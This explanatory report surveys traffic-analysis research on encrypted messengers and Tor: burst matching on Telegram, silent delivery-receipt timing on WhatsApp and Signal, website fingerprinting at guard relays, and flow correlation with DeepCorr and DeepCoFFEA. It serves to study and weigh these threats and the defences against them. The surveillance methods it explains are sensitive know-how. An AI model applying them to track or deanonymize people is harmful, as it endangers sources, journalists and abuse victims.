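The comparison has weaknesses. The network was trained on only 2,500 examples, and its input showed only whether each second of traffic contained a burst, while the statistical test also used the size of each burst. The test set held 200 matching pairs and 4,000 non-matching ones, so the difference at 15 minutes is only about ten pairs and might be chance. The difference at three minutes is far too large for that. A bigger network with more data might well match the statistical test, but a modestly equipped agency could do this kind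 of monitoring without advanced AI.

### What a VPN changes

A VPN hides which packets go to Telegram, but not the bursts of traffic. With a VPN alone, or with ordinary Tor, the match-counting test still found 85% of users. Its false-positive rate was 5 in 1,000, so it would wrongly flag 5,000 of every million innocent people.

Other traffic inside the VPN helped more. When the test computer was also loading web pages, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. But the researchers had timed these page loads to resemble messages, so ordinary browsing might hide less.

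They also built a proxy that pads messages, adds dummy ones and delays real ones. Padding and dummies lowered recall to 62% for an observer who did not know about the proxy. For an observer who knew about it and had trained a neural network on the disguised traffic, recall was 25% with an average delay of half a second and 15% with a delay of one second. A delay of that length would hardly bother someone reading a news channel, but people in a live conversation would notice it, which helps to explain why messaging companies have been reluctant to add such cover traffic.

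### Private conversations and calls

An observer trying to link the hospital employee to the reporter would have to match the traffic on their two connections, because they are chatting privately rather than through a channel. Aoun (2025) studied this case in *Inferring communication pairs in end-to-end encrypted messaging applications*, a master's thesis from the University of Illinois. Aoun modelled user behaviour from real WhatsApp data, used the model to simulate conversations, and worked out what network traffic they would produce. Message timing, packet sizes and delivery notifications all helped to identify a target's conversation partner. The thesis supports the idea that private chats leak in the same way as channels, but because its users were simulated, it can't establish how often an observer of real users would be right.

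The size of the search matters even more here than for channels. If a method for pairing people had the false-positive rate that Bahramali and colleagues achieved with an hour of traffic, an agency looking for one employee's correspondents among a million people would get about 50 false candidates. Finding every pair of correspondents among them would require testing about 500 billion pairs and would produce about 25 million false matches. An observer who starts from a suspect is therefore a much greater threat than one trying to map a whole country's private conversations from packets alone.

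Some activities are easier to recognise than correspondents. Bahramali and colleagues cite 2014 work in which Coull and Dyer inferred the operating system, the type of action and, to some degree, the language of the conversation from Apple's encrypted iMessage traffic. Park and Kim later recognised users' activities on KakaoTalk, a Korean messenger.

Calls can reveal who is talking to whom without any statistical analysis, because WhatsApp and Signal often connect the two phones directly to reduce delay. Each person's internet provider can then see the other phone's network address, and the other person's provider knows which customer was using it. Both apps let users send all calls through the app's servers instead, which may reduce call quality. Signal does this automatically when the caller isn't in the user's contacts. A relayed call is still a steady stream of packets that starts and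 stops at about the same time on both connections, so an observer who can see both may be able to match them.

Software errors can also expose network addresses. In November 2026, WhatsApp fixed an Android flaw that did so, and The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Patches 3 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that scammers may already have used it. An update can remove such a flaw, but the bursts that reveal a Telegram administrator come from the app's normal operation.

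### What delivery receipts tell a stranger

Everything so far requires access to a network or to a company's servers. Receipts can give information to someone who has neither.

Signal shows the sender whether a message has reached the service, reached the recipient's device and, if both people allow it, been read (Signal's *How do I know if my message was delivered or read* explains the symbols). WhatsApp has a similar system. Users can turn off read receipts in both apps, but not delivery receipts, because the apps need them. Once the recipient's phone confirms that it has decrypted a message, the sender's phone can delete the key, so someone who later steals that phone can't use the key to decrypt an intercepted copy.

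A delivery receipt travels from the recipient's phone through the server to the sender, and the delay depends on where the phone is and what it is doing. In 2023, Schnitzler and colleagues used these delays to narrow down a person's location, for example to Germany or the United Arab Emirates, and to tell whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Their method needed an ongoing conversation, and every measurement sent the target a visible message, so it would have been hard to continue for long without arousing suspicion.

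In *Careless Whisper*, Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues (2024) found that WhatsApp and Signal could return delivery receipts without showing the recipient anything. The sender needed only the person's phone number and did not have to be a contact. A stranger could therefore measure the receipt delay repeatedly for hours without the target being able to notice.

On the two iPhone models that the researchers examined most closely, receipt times made it easy to tell what state the phone was in. WhatsApp receipts took about two seconds when the screen was off, about one second when it was on, and about a third of a second when the user had the app open. Android phones varied more by model, but receipt times differed between screen on and screen off on every phone tested. On a computer, the delay showed whether WhatsApp was in the active Firefox tab.

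The number of devices came from a different source, the users' encryption keys. Both services give each of a user's devices its own key, and other users' apps have to fetch these keys before they can send anything, so anyone can count the devices. Each device also sends its own receipts, which show when it is online, and small differences between versions of the app can reveal the operating system. A desktop computer that comes online every weekday at nine is probably in an office, and a phone that goes offline every night may belong to someone who switches to airplane mode to sleep.

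heise's *What WhatsApp and Signal reveal, despite encryption* (2025), a report from a conference talk by two of the researchers, points out a more immediate danger. Someone who knows when a phone is in use could time a physical attack to seize it while it is unlocked. None of this reveals what the person writes or to whom. It is closer to watching the lights in someone's windows, except that the watcher can be in another country.

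### One journey to the office

To see whether the signals were still visible outside the laboratory, the researchers monitored a colleague one evening from an account that had never been in contact with the colleague's. At first, a phone and a home computer were responding. At 19:28 the computer stopped responding, and soon afterwards the phone's response delays changed as it switched from Wi-Fi to the mobile network. The delays changed again during a phone call. At 19:45 the phone was back on Wi-Fi, and shortly afterwards a work laptop, which the researchers could identify as an Apple computer, came online.

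This demonstration involved only one person, a co-author of the paper, who told the other researchers afterwards what had happened so that they could label the measurements. Without that help, an observer could have seen that one computer went off and another came on, but might have mistaken the phone call for some other activity. Gegenhuber and colleagues also did not test how often a program would correctly classify the state of an unknown phone, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with those for Telegram. The evidence is strongest for the number of devices and whether they are online, good for screen use on phones that the observer has studied in advance, and weaker for the activities and routines that one might infer from these.

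Base rates are less of a problem here than in mass surveillance. The observer has already picked the target and wants to know when that person is awake, at work or on the phone, all of which happen every day. A former partner or an employer can also check a guess against what they already know about the target.

The researchers also tested a third messenger, Threema, which did not let strangers monitor users silently. It sends delivery receipts only for ordinary messages, which the recipient sees, and only one per message however many devices the recipient has. A messenger can therefore be end-to-end encrypted and still prevent such monitoring by restricting when phones send receipts.

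### How the companies have responded

Gegenhuber and colleagues reported the problem to Signal and to Meta, which owns WhatsApp, on 5 September 2024. Meta confirmed receipt that month but sent nothing of substance for almost a year. In August 2025 it told the researchers again that it had passed the report to its engineers. Signal had not replied by then. In November 2024 the researchers noticed that the leak through Firefox had apparently gone, though nobody had explained why.

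Pressure grew in December 2025, after an outside developer published a program that monitored WhatsApp users in this way. heise's *WhatsApp and Signal* quotes the project's statement that both apps were still vulnerable. The problem lies in delivery receipts, not the read receipts described in the article, so turning off read receipts does not solve it. When heise asked WhatsApp about a fix, it received an AI-generated answer that gave no date.

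Signal's developers pointed out that users can already stop others from finding them by phone number and give out a username instead. According to the developers, nobody can then send them anything, or get receipts from them, without knowing the username. This should help people whose number is widely known but who talk to only a few people on Signal. It does little for a journalist who publishes a username so that sources can get in touch.

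WhatsApp has an option to block messages from unknown accounts once they exceed a number it does not disclose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *How to: Use WhatsApp*, last reviewed in March 2026, warns that some of the app's most useful security features are off by default.

It is less clear whether Signal has changed its behaviour without announcing it. In a Privacy Guides forum thread titled *Apps REFUSE TO PATCH "Design Flaw" that tracks EVERYTHING you do*, one user could not get any delivery receipts from strangers on Signal and wondered whether the company had changed something. Another cited a claim from Signal's own forum that users send receipts only to people whose message requests they have accepted or who share a group with them. Neither had repeated the Vienna experiment, and a modified app might still get receipts where an ordinary one does not. beantaco (2026), a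 participant in the thread, asked the makers of a Signal variant for a protective feature at the end of March and knew of no fix by Signal at that time.

The most authoritative update is Gegenhuber's May 2026 thesis, which lists the state of each disclosure. Signal was still publicly discussing countermeasures, and WhatsApp had acknowledged the reports and was working on them. Neither had announced a complete fix. The protections known by late 2026 are only partial.

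| Protection | Where | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the account from phone-number searches | Signal, optional | Contacts and anyone who knows the username |
| Blocking large numbers of messages from unknown accounts | WhatsApp, optional | Contacts and strangers who stay below the secret limit |
| Limiting how fast an account can send | Signal | Slower monitoring |
| Removing the timing difference between browser tabs | WhatsApp in Firefox | Phones |

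Signal may also come to depend less on phone numbers. In August, Techlore's *Signal's Biggest Update In Years* (2026) pointed its audience to news of registration without a phone number. A stranger who knows only someone's phone number could not reach an account registered without it.

Limits on sending speed have already helped against a related attack, which drains a phone's battery. The researchers could send WhatsApp users so much invisible data that three phones lost between 14% and 18% of their battery in an hour, compared with less than 1% when idle. Signal's limits were much stricter, and an hour of the same attack drained only 1% of the battery on the phone they tested.

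Gegenhuber and colleagues propose several stronger remedies. Apps could send no receipts to strangers, discard invalid messages without confirming them, and coordinate a user's devices to send a single receipt. They could also delay each receipt by a few seconds, chosen at random, which most people would never notice. The researchers think this delay alone would easily prevent tracking by timing. That seems optimistic, since random delays average out over many measurements. The delay would work best with a limit on how many receipts one account can collect, and it would not hide how many devices a person uses.

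Contacts are harder to guard against than strangers, because people want their contacts to know that a message has arrived. The user beantaco asked for a switch to turn off delivery receipts for individual contacts, giving the examples of an abusive partner, a prying boss, and an activist whose comrade's phone has been seized. Blocking a contact would stop the receipts, but it would also stop the messages, and they might notice.

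## Tor browsing: recognising websites from traffic patterns

Anyone watching a phone's connection can tell that its owner uses Signal or Telegram, because the packets go straight to the company's servers. Tor is designed to hide the destination as well. Volunteers run most of the network's thousands of relays, and most people use it through Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox.

### Three relays and equal-sized cells

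Suppose the hospital employee from the earlier example uses Tor Browser to read a newspaper's guide for anonymous sources. The Tor software chooses three relays and wraps the request in three layers of encryption, one for each relay. The first relay, the guard, removes the outer layer, which reveals only which relay comes next. The middle relay does the same. The exit relay removes the last layer, which reveals the newspaper's website as the destination, and forwards the request there. The reply returns along the same route, known as a circuit.

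The guard therefore has the employee's network address and the exit has the website's, but neither has both. The internet provider sees only an encrypted connection to the guard. Tor Browser uses a separate circuit for each site the user opens and normally replaces circuits after about ten minutes, but it keeps the same guard for months because frequent changes would eventually lead most users to a guard run by someone hostile. However, a user who does pick a hostile guard stays with it for a long time.

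Tor also removes an obvious clue, the size of individual packets, by cutting all data into cells of 512 bytes (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*). But loading a page still takes a certain number of cells in a certain order. The browser sends a short request and receives the text of the page as a run of incoming cells. It then requests the images, fonts and scripts that the page needs, and each arrives as another run. A page with forty icons therefore produces many short runs instead of the one long run produced by a single large photograph.

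A page load can be written as a sequence such as +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, where +1 is a cell from the user and −1 is a cell to the user. Real sequences are hundreds or thousands of cells long, so two different pages seldom produce the same one. Two loads of the same page also differ slightly, because advertisements change and cells arrive in a different order. Recognising a page therefore means finding what its loads have in common.

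Researchers call this website fingerprinting. The observer only needs to watch the user's side of the network, as an internet provider, Wi-Fi operator or guard relay can. Flow correlation, by contrast, requires watching both ends of the circuit.

### Near-perfect scores in the laboratory

In 2018, Sirinam, Imani, Juarez and Wright published Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network that correctly identified more than 98% of the page loads in their recordings of the 95 websites described earlier.

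Deep Fingerprinting is a convolutional network, a type first developed for images. It slides short filters along the sequence of +1s and −1s, and each filter produces a high value wherever a particular local pattern occurs, such as a brief request followed by a long reply. Later layers detect combinations of these patterns. The network does not use the timing of the cells.

The 98% figure comes from a closed world, in which the user visits only sites on the observer's list. In an open world the user may visit any page, and the program must also detect when a page belongs to none of the listed sites. Sirinam and colleagues tested this using page loads from other sites in the same dataset, and Deep Fingerprinting still did well. But a script produced all the recordings by opening one page at a time, whereas people often keep several tabs open.

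### Doubts at the Tor Project

The non-profit Tor Project, which develops the software, had been sceptical for years. Mike Perry, one of its developers, set out the objections in November 2013 in *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*. He pointed out that most studies recognised individual pages, although their titles referred to websites, and a large site has thousands of pages. Each page also has at least eight common traffic patterns, depending on whether the browser has already stored parts of it, runs JavaScript and blocks advertisements.

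Perry worried most about false positives. With a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which was typical of the studies, the chance that a user who loads 100 unrelated innocent pages triggers at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

After 1,000 pages, the chance that a user has been wrongly flagged at least once is 86.5%. An agency trying to list everyone who read about a particular protest would soon have most Tor users on its list. Perry concluded that minimal defences would keep the attack unusable, though the argument is weaker if the observer already suspects a few people.

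Later measurements supported some of the other doubts. Juarez and colleagues showed in 2014 that accuracy drops significantly when users have several tabs open, or when their browser version or location differs from the observer's, according to *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022). Accuracy also drops as the training recordings age and websites change.

### Learning from real visits at an exit relay

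Testing the method on real visits requires recordings labelled with the website visited. A guard can't provide these labels because it can't observe which websites its users visit. Cherubin and colleagues realised that an exit relay could provide them. It has to look up each website's address, which reveals the domain (such as example.com), and it handles nearly the same sequence of cells as the guard, but it can't observe who the user is.

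The researchers ran an exit relay for a week in July 2020 and observed 3.9 million circuits to 671,149 different websites. For each circuit, their program guessed the website, compared the guess with the actual site, updated its model and discarded the recording. It used a form of the triplet training that Creţu and colleagues applied to phone records, and represented each site by the average position of all its visits.

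The program became less accurate as the observer tried to recognise more sites. It was right more than 95% of the time with five popular sites, less than 80% with 25 and less than 60% with 100. Some sites were also much easier to recognise than others.

Less popular sites were harder still. In a sample spanning all levels of popularity, the program missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 out of 307 sites. Its overall accuracy was still about 60%, because one extremely busy site was easy to recognise. The researchers suspect that this site's traffic came from Tor Browser checking for updates.

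Another week-long test, in April 2021, compared a model trained on scripted visits with one trained on real ones. The measure was average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the most favourable of ten sets of five sites, the model trained on real visits scored 0.52 and the one trained on scripted visits scored 0.03. This suggested that years of laboratory results were a poor guide to how well such models recognise the sites real users visit.

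The researchers concluded that the attack might work against a small number of sites but was probably infeasible for more. To protect users, they replaced the names of websites with codes and destroyed the key afterwards. They consulted the Tor Research Safety Board beforehand and never tried to classify real users' traffic at a guard, where they could have linked a visit to a person. Because of these precautions, nobody could check the results against the same data.

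*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024) presents the first dataset of genuine Tor traffic, recorded for research on website fingerprinting. Jansen, Wails and Johnson argue in the paper that recordings of scripted browsing misrepresent real traffic.

### Real background traffic at a guard relay

In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (March 2026), Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They observed traffic at a guard relay and combined real traffic from its users with scripted visits to the pages they wanted to recognise.

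The researchers ran a guard in Canada for more than a year before recording. They chose 103 pages from websites ranked just outside the 10,000 most popular, so that real users would rarely visit them. Computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom then opened each page at least 200 times through this guard. The guard also recorded cell sequences from other people's connections, which served as the unwatched background.

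The guard carried about 1.3 million client circuits a day, but many were never used or carried very little data. The researchers removed obvious abuse and circuits too short to be a visit to one of the watched pages, which left about 1% of the total. Removing the short circuits made the test harder, because a classifier could have rejected them easily. The dataset, including a second round of recordings for Conflux, contains over 800,000 page loads. About 112,000 of these are real users' traffic, and the rest are scripted visits.

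For the main test, the researchers trained each program on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada, with background traffic recorded a month apart. An observer would face a similar mismatch, because a target's connection is never quite like the observer's own. Deep Fingerprinting, by then eight years old, performed best. It correctly identified the page in 92.2% of visits to watched pages. When one load in eleven was of a watched page (a base rate of 9%), its precision was 95.6%.

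On the laboratory recordings from 2018, the same program had a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 94.0% at the same base rate. Real background traffic had therefore made hardly any difference, although many critics of laboratory studies had expected it to.

Because Tor Browser uses a separate circuit for each site, a guard can separate the traffic of several open tabs, which answers one of the old objections. But an internet provider sees all circuits mixed together in a single encrypted connection. When the researchers imitated the provider's view by separating page loads only by time, precision was still 93.6% and recall 90.5%. Their scripts didn't browse in several tabs at once, though, so the test shows little about how well a provider could recognise the sites visited by a user who does.

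Because the study recorded strangers' traffic, it needed privacy safeguards. The guard never wrote users' addresses to disk and did not know their destinations. It kept only the direction and relative timing of cells, with temporary labels that the researchers removed before sharing the data. For the first year, they are sharing the real traffic only with researchers who sign an agreement. Counting false alarms meant running the classifiers on real people's page loads, but nothing in the recordings could connect an alarm to a person.

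### Pages instead of domains

The two studies differ mainly in what the programs learned to recognise. An exit relay reveals which domain a user visits but not which page, so Cherubin and colleagues had to give every page on a site the same label. For example, a newspaper's front page, a short article and a video page all shared one label, although they produce very different traffic. The page that a target visits might hardly appear among the training examples.

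Shadbeh and colleagues could label each page accurately, because their own computers had opened it. They argue that an observer would do the same, since nobody has to train on exit traffic. If an agency wants to know who reads a particular guide for whistleblowers, it can open that guide a few hundred times to collect training examples.

They name two other possible causes. Cherubin and colleagues trained their program at one end of the circuit but would have had to use it at the other, where cells arrive in a slightly different order. In one test with 50 sites, switching ends reduced accuracy from 76% to 65%. Some of their sites also had as few as ten training examples, according to Shadbeh and colleagues.

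Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, simulated the change of position and corrected for it. Shadbeh and colleagues report that the median F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was still only 0.35, so position was probably not the main cause. The remaining explanations are the labels and the small number of examples, and nobody can separate their effects now that the original data are gone. The two may also reinforce each other, because dividing a few examples among many pages leaves almost none for each.

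### Other networks and later months

Older methods had a surprising advantage when the network changed. The table shows the recall of the five methods that Shadbeh and colleagues tested. For the last column, they trained the methods on visits from the British computer and tested them on visits from the same computer half a year later.

| Method | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Trained and tested on both | Six months after training |
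|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting (2016) | 30.7% | 91.5% | 48.2% |
| Deep Fingerprinting (2018) | 92.2% | 96.6% | 58.0% |
| Tik-Tok (2019) | 84.4% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Robust Fingerprinting (2023) | 3.1% | 96.8% | 67.3% |
| Holmes (2024) | 0.4% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The two newest methods failed almost completely on the unfamiliar network, although they did very well when the training data included it. The likely reason is timing. Robust Fingerprinting counts how many cells travel in each direction in slots of about 44 milliseconds. Round trips to the guard took about 150 milliseconds longer from Australia than from Canada, which put many cells in the wrong slots. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of cell directions, so a slower connection hardly affects it.

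To confirm this, the researchers added random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between cells. At a fixed false-positive rate of 0.5%, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell by about three percentage points, while Robust Fingerprinting's fell from 98% to 31%. An observer who doesn't know what a target's connection is like would do better with Deep Fingerprinting, the simpler method.

Changes to the pages themselves hurt every method. Robust Fingerprinting held up best, with recall falling from 95.5% to 87.5% after two months and 67.3% after six. Its precision fell less, from 98.9% to 85.7% at the 9% base rate, so it mostly missed visits and raised relatively few extra false alarms. Outdated training data is only a temporary obstacle for an observer, who can record the pages again. Deep Fingerprinting needed only 70 visits to each page to reach 90% recall on the unfamiliar network.

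Blocking a page while it loads would be harder. On the unfamiliar network, Deep Fingerprinting needed traffic from 90% of a page load to reach about 80% recall, and by then the user would have most of the page.

### Conflux, Tor's traffic splitting

The results so far come from before Tor widely adopted Conflux, which splits the traffic of a page load between two circuits. The circuits end at the same exit relay but usually have different guards. According to the Tor Project's *Tor 0.4.8.4 stable release* (2023), Conflux became available to the whole network in August 2023. It is meant to make Tor faster by letting traffic avoid congested relays, but Tor's developers had long seen a possible privacy benefit. Dingledine (2013), in *Would Conflux have a positive effect against website fingerprinting?*, expected it to help a lot against observers at a relay. It does nothing against an internet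 provider, which sees both circuits.

Shadbeh and colleagues tested this with new recordings of 112 pages, in which one of the two circuits always passed through their guard. In about 65% of the visits, less than half of the page load went through the guard. Deep Fingerprinting, again trained in Australia and tested in Canada, now detected only 28.7% of the visits to watched pages, and its precision at the 9% base rate fell to 55.8%. Robust Fingerprinting did better when its training data came from Britain, whose connection to the guard was about as fast as Canada's.

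But Conflux sends more traffic over whichever circuit currently has the shorter round trip, so a guard on a faster route sees more of the page and is more likely to see its beginning, which is the most distinctive part. The researchers simulated this advantage by slowing the Canadian computer's connections to all other guards. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Robust Fingerprinting's recall was 52.2% without an advantage and 88.1% with a 128-millisecond advantage. The guard's median share of a page load rose from about 42% to 76%. Almost all the improvement in recall came from visits where the guard saw the start of the page.

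The researchers think such an advantage is achievable in practice, particularly for a guard close to the user. That is plausible for some users, but the experiment doesn't show how many. A real guard can't control how fast the others are, and a user whose other guards are also nearby would be better protected. Conflux also doesn't cover all traffic. After removing spam, the researchers classified about 74% of the remaining real circuits as not using it. They suggest several reasons, including outdated software and visits to onion services (websites that exist only inside Tor), which Conflux doesn't support.

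### When the watched pages are rare

A base rate of 9% could be realistic for an observer who follows a few people already under suspicion, but hardly for one who monitors everyone at a guard. Shadbeh and colleagues estimate that at most one in 10,000 random page loads would be a visit to one of their watched pages, and so argue that few of the real users' page loads could have been such visits.

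They show that precision falls sharply as watched pages become rarer. This report's own estimate applies the earlier base-rate formula to their main result. For 1,000 loads of watched pages and 10,000 loads of other pages, a recall of 92.2% gives 922 correct flags, and a precision of 95.6% means that about 42 flags are wrong. If all 42 are loads of unwatched pages, the false-positive rate is about 0.42%.

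Now let only one load in 1,000 be of a watched page, so that the same 1,000 visits occur among 999,000 others. There are still 922 correct flags, but about 4,240 wrong ones:

922 / (922 + 4,240) ≈ 18%.

The true figure is probably slightly higher, because some of the 42 wrong flags were visits to one watched page that the program mistook for another, and these would not increase with background traffic. The researchers also report precision at a base rate of one in two, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake. Precision would then be about 21% at a base rate of one in 1,000, and only 2% to 3% at one in 10,000.

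A stricter threshold for flagging a page reduces false alarms but misses more visits. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Deep Fingerprinting made mistakes on less than a quarter of the visits for 97% of the watched pages. At a rate of 0.05%, it did so for only 71%. If overall recall at the stricter setting were 75%, and one in 1,000 visits were to a watched page, precision would be about 60%.

The researchers also cut the false-positive rate at 90% recall from about 0.8% to 0.2% by increasing the number of background page loads used in training from 2,000 to 20,000. A large agency could collect far more, and nobody yet knows where the improvement would stop. But the false-positive rates in this study are still far above the one in a million that Perry considered necessary in 2013.

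### What scripted visits leave out

No study has yet shown that a program trained on scripted visits can recognise real people's visits to the same pages at these success rates. Shadbeh and colleagues used real background traffic, but a script produced every visit to a watched page, in testing as well as training. These visits were unusually clean because the script opened the page, waited for it to load and closed the browser, whereas a person might click a link halfway through or open a second page on the same site over the same circuit.

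Cherubin and colleagues measured a score of 0.03 for a model trained on scripted visits, which is a reason for caution. But that model was trained on visits to only a few pages of a site and tested on real visits to any of its pages, so the problem with domain labels may explain much of its failure. Shadbeh and colleagues say the next step is to test visits by real users with the exact page as the label. This is difficult to do ethically. Volunteers could record their visits, but Cherubin and colleagues decided against using them because volunteers would not represent the variety of Tor's users.

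The study also leaves a gap around pages that change constantly. Social media and other popular sites show each visitor something different, and the study avoided the most popular sites. The researchers argue that the most sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters and platforms for whistleblowers, are often static. They add that Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes, so users often must go through a site's login page, which changes little. Both points are reasonable, but the study did not measure either.

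Some pages are easier to recognise than others. About 48% of the watched pages needed fewer than 20 training visits for Deep Fingerprinting to recognise three-quarters of their loads, while six pages never reached that level even with 200. So the operator of a sensitive website can't tell from averages how recognisable its own pages are.

### The defences Tor has deployed

The 2013 critique remains the fullest public statement of the Tor Project's position, but it predates both deep learning on Tor traffic and the tests with real users' data. In a later post, *New low cost traffic analysis attacks and mitigations*, the Tor Project invited researchers to develop cover traffic against website fingerprinting that it could easily deploy. A participant in a thread on its forum, *Paper on success of website fingerprinting attacks against Tor*, summarised the 2026 study, but the discussion soon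 turned to a different way of tracking browsers.

Tor already sends two kinds of dummy traffic, according to the Tor Project's specification. One kind, connection-level padding, travels only between neighbouring points, such as the user's computer and the guard. The guard can distinguish it from real cells, but an outside observer can't. According to *Connection-level padding*, another part of the specification, its purpose is to blur the traffic summaries that internet providers' equipment routinely keeps. It was not designed to disguise a page load from someone recording every packet.

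Circuit-level padding can travel further along the circuit, hidden inside Tor's encryption so the guard can't pick it out. Website fingerprinting was one reason for building this system, according to *Towards Effective and Efficient Padding Machines for Tor* (2020). But the padding in use only makes the first few cells of a connection to an onion service look like those of an ordinary circuit, according to *Circuit-level padding*. This hides what kind of site the user is opening but does little to hide which ordinary page it is.

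Tor may add more padding. Arti, the Tor Project's new version of the Tor software, gained experimental support for circuit padding in October 2025 (wesleyac, 2025, *Arti 1.6.0 released*). It still needs a padding scheme that is effective without using too much of the bandwidth that volunteers provide. In *Lightening the Load*, Khajavi and Wang, who also co-wrote the 2026 study, propose one that makes groups of pages produce similar traffic, with a mathematical guarantee and less overhead than earlier schemes of this type.

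*Website fingerprinting on Nym* examines a newer anonymity network that delays packets for random periods to make them harder to follow. The delays instead made pages easier to recognise, because they helped distinguish incoming packets from outgoing ones.

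## Tor timing: matching the two ends of a connection

Website fingerprinting uses only the traffic on the user's side, so it can recognise only pages that the observer has recorded beforehand. An observer who also sees the traffic leaving Tor can use flow correlation, which matches the timing and size of traffic at the two ends and works for any destination without prior recordings. Suppose a newspaper's server sends three bursts of data to an exit relay, and a moment after each one, a burst of about the same size reaches the hospital employee's computer from a guard. The two streams probably belong to the same connection, and together they give the observer both the newspaper's address and the employee's.

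Tor could make this much harder by delaying packets and mixing them with other people's, as mix networks do. *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) explains that Tor's relays don't change packet timing because doing so would slow connections down. Tor's designers wanted a network fast enough for ordinary browsing, and a slow one would also attract fewer users to hide among. *DeepCoFFEA* (Oh, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the designers acknowledged from the start that flow correlation can work and aimed to protect users from weaker observers.

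### Who can watch both ends

An adversary can see both ends of a connection by running relays. *Onion-Routed Multi-Circuit Key Establishment for Quantum-Resilient Sessions* (2026) repeats the classical estimate that an adversary with a share *f* of the relays controls both ends of about *f*² of all circuits. With a tenth of the relays, that would be 1% of circuits. The risk is uneven across users because Tor Browser keeps the same guard for months. About 10% of users would have a hostile guard, and the adversary would control both ends of about a tenth of their circuits. The other 90% would have no circuits exposed this way until their guard changed.

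Tor also favours fast relays, so a few powerful ones can carry a large share of its traffic. In simulations for *ActiveFlowMark* (2026), five hostile relays served as the exit for more than 10% of circuits, though the simulated network only approximated the real one.

Companies that carry internet traffic can be on both sides of a Tor connection without running any relays. Nasr and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of Tor circuits were exposed to a single such network. In Gegenhuber's trial measurement of connections from a research centre to the Tor Project's website, the German hosting company Hetzner had a 22.4% chance of being on both sides.

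### DeepCorr

Matching the two ends of a connection is not easy even for an observer who sees both, because congested relays delay packets irregularly and data often leaves Tor in packets of different sizes from those that entered. The best earlier method, RAPTOR, used a standard statistical measure of correlation. It needed about 100 MB of traffic from each connection, far more than most page loads transfer, and its evaluation covered only 50 connections.

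DeepCorr instead learned from examples how Tor distorts traffic. Its neural network takes two recordings, one from each end, as rows of packet sizes and gaps between packets. The first filters compare the same quantity at both ends, and later layers combine sizes and gaps. The network then outputs the probability that the two recordings belong to the same connection. For training, Nasr and colleagues opened thousands of popular websites through Tor and recorded both ends on their own computers, so they collected nobody else's traffic.

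With about 900 packets from each connection, DeepCorr matched connections correctly 96% of the time, compared with 4% for RAPTOR. With 300 packets and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it found 80% of the true matches, while earlier methods found fewer than 5%. DeepCorr did about as well on circuits and websites outside its training data, but it needed retraining roughly once a month.

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is much worse here than it sounds, because the program has to compare every connection at one end with every connection at the other. If an observer records both ends of *N* connections, only *N* of the *N*² possible pairs are correct, and

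precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate × (N − 1)).

The test set contained about 25,000 connections. At these rates, DeepCorr would find 20,000 correct pairs and wrongly flag about 625,000 others, so 3% of the pairs it flagged would be correct.

### DeepCoFFEA

Oh and colleagues designed DeepCoFFEA to reduce both false matches and computing time. It places similar recordings close together on a map, as Creţu and colleagues did with phone records, but uses a separate neural network for each end of the connection. DeepCorr has to run its network on all *N*² pairs, whereas DeepCoFFEA runs its networks only on the individual recordings and then measures the distances between them, which is quick.

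It also divides 25 seconds of each connection into 11 overlapping windows, compares them separately, and counts a pair as a match if at least nine windows match. A single window wrongly matched 12% of unrelated pairs. Requiring nine matches reduced this to 0.13% and still found 98% of the true pairs. If errors in different windows were independent, fewer than one unrelated pair in four million would have been wrongly matched. The actual rate was thousands of times higher, presumably because neighbouring windows share traffic and connections that look alike at one moment often still look alike a few seconds later.

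The table compares the two methods on 10,000 connections at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The precision figures follow from the formula above.

| | DeepCorr | DeepCoFFEA |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 7.6% | 85% |
| Precision | 7% | 46% |
| Computing time | 5.5 days | 25 minutes |

DeepCoFFEA worked about as well on traffic recorded 14 months apart from its training data. After the researchers trained it on disguised traffic, its recall against three defences was between 84% and 95%, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

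### When most connections have no partner

These tests made both methods look better than they would in practice, because every connection recorded at one end had a match at the other. A real observer watches only some of the relays, so it sees just one end of most of the connections it records.

*InstantCoFFEA* (2026) uses simulations to estimate how much this matters in Tor, which had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users in May 2026. In one scenario, an adversary running relays sees 13,889 connections on the guard side and 36,300 on the exit side. Only 352 of the possible pairs are true matches, or about one in 1.4 million. With the recall and false-positive rate in the table, DeepCoFFEA would find about 300 of these matches and wrongly flag about 50,000 other pairs, so its precision would be 0.6%. For half of the flagged pairs to be correct, it would need a false-positive rate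 of about 1 in 1.7 million.

Researchers are now designing methods for these conditions. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to the most informative windows, which helps when packets are missing, and compares each connection only with those near it on the map. It reports up to 60% higher recall than earlier methods in noisy conditions, with less than half the computing time. *InstantCoFFEA* also proposes a method meant to be fast and accurate at realistic scale, so 0.6% is not a permanent limit, although true pairs remain rare however fast the search is.

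An observer who compared a single exit-side connection with all 13,889 on the guard side would get only one or two false matches. But only about 1% of exit-side connections have a guard-side partner that the observer can see, so a match would nearly always be wrong unless the observer had another reason to think they were watching the user's guard.

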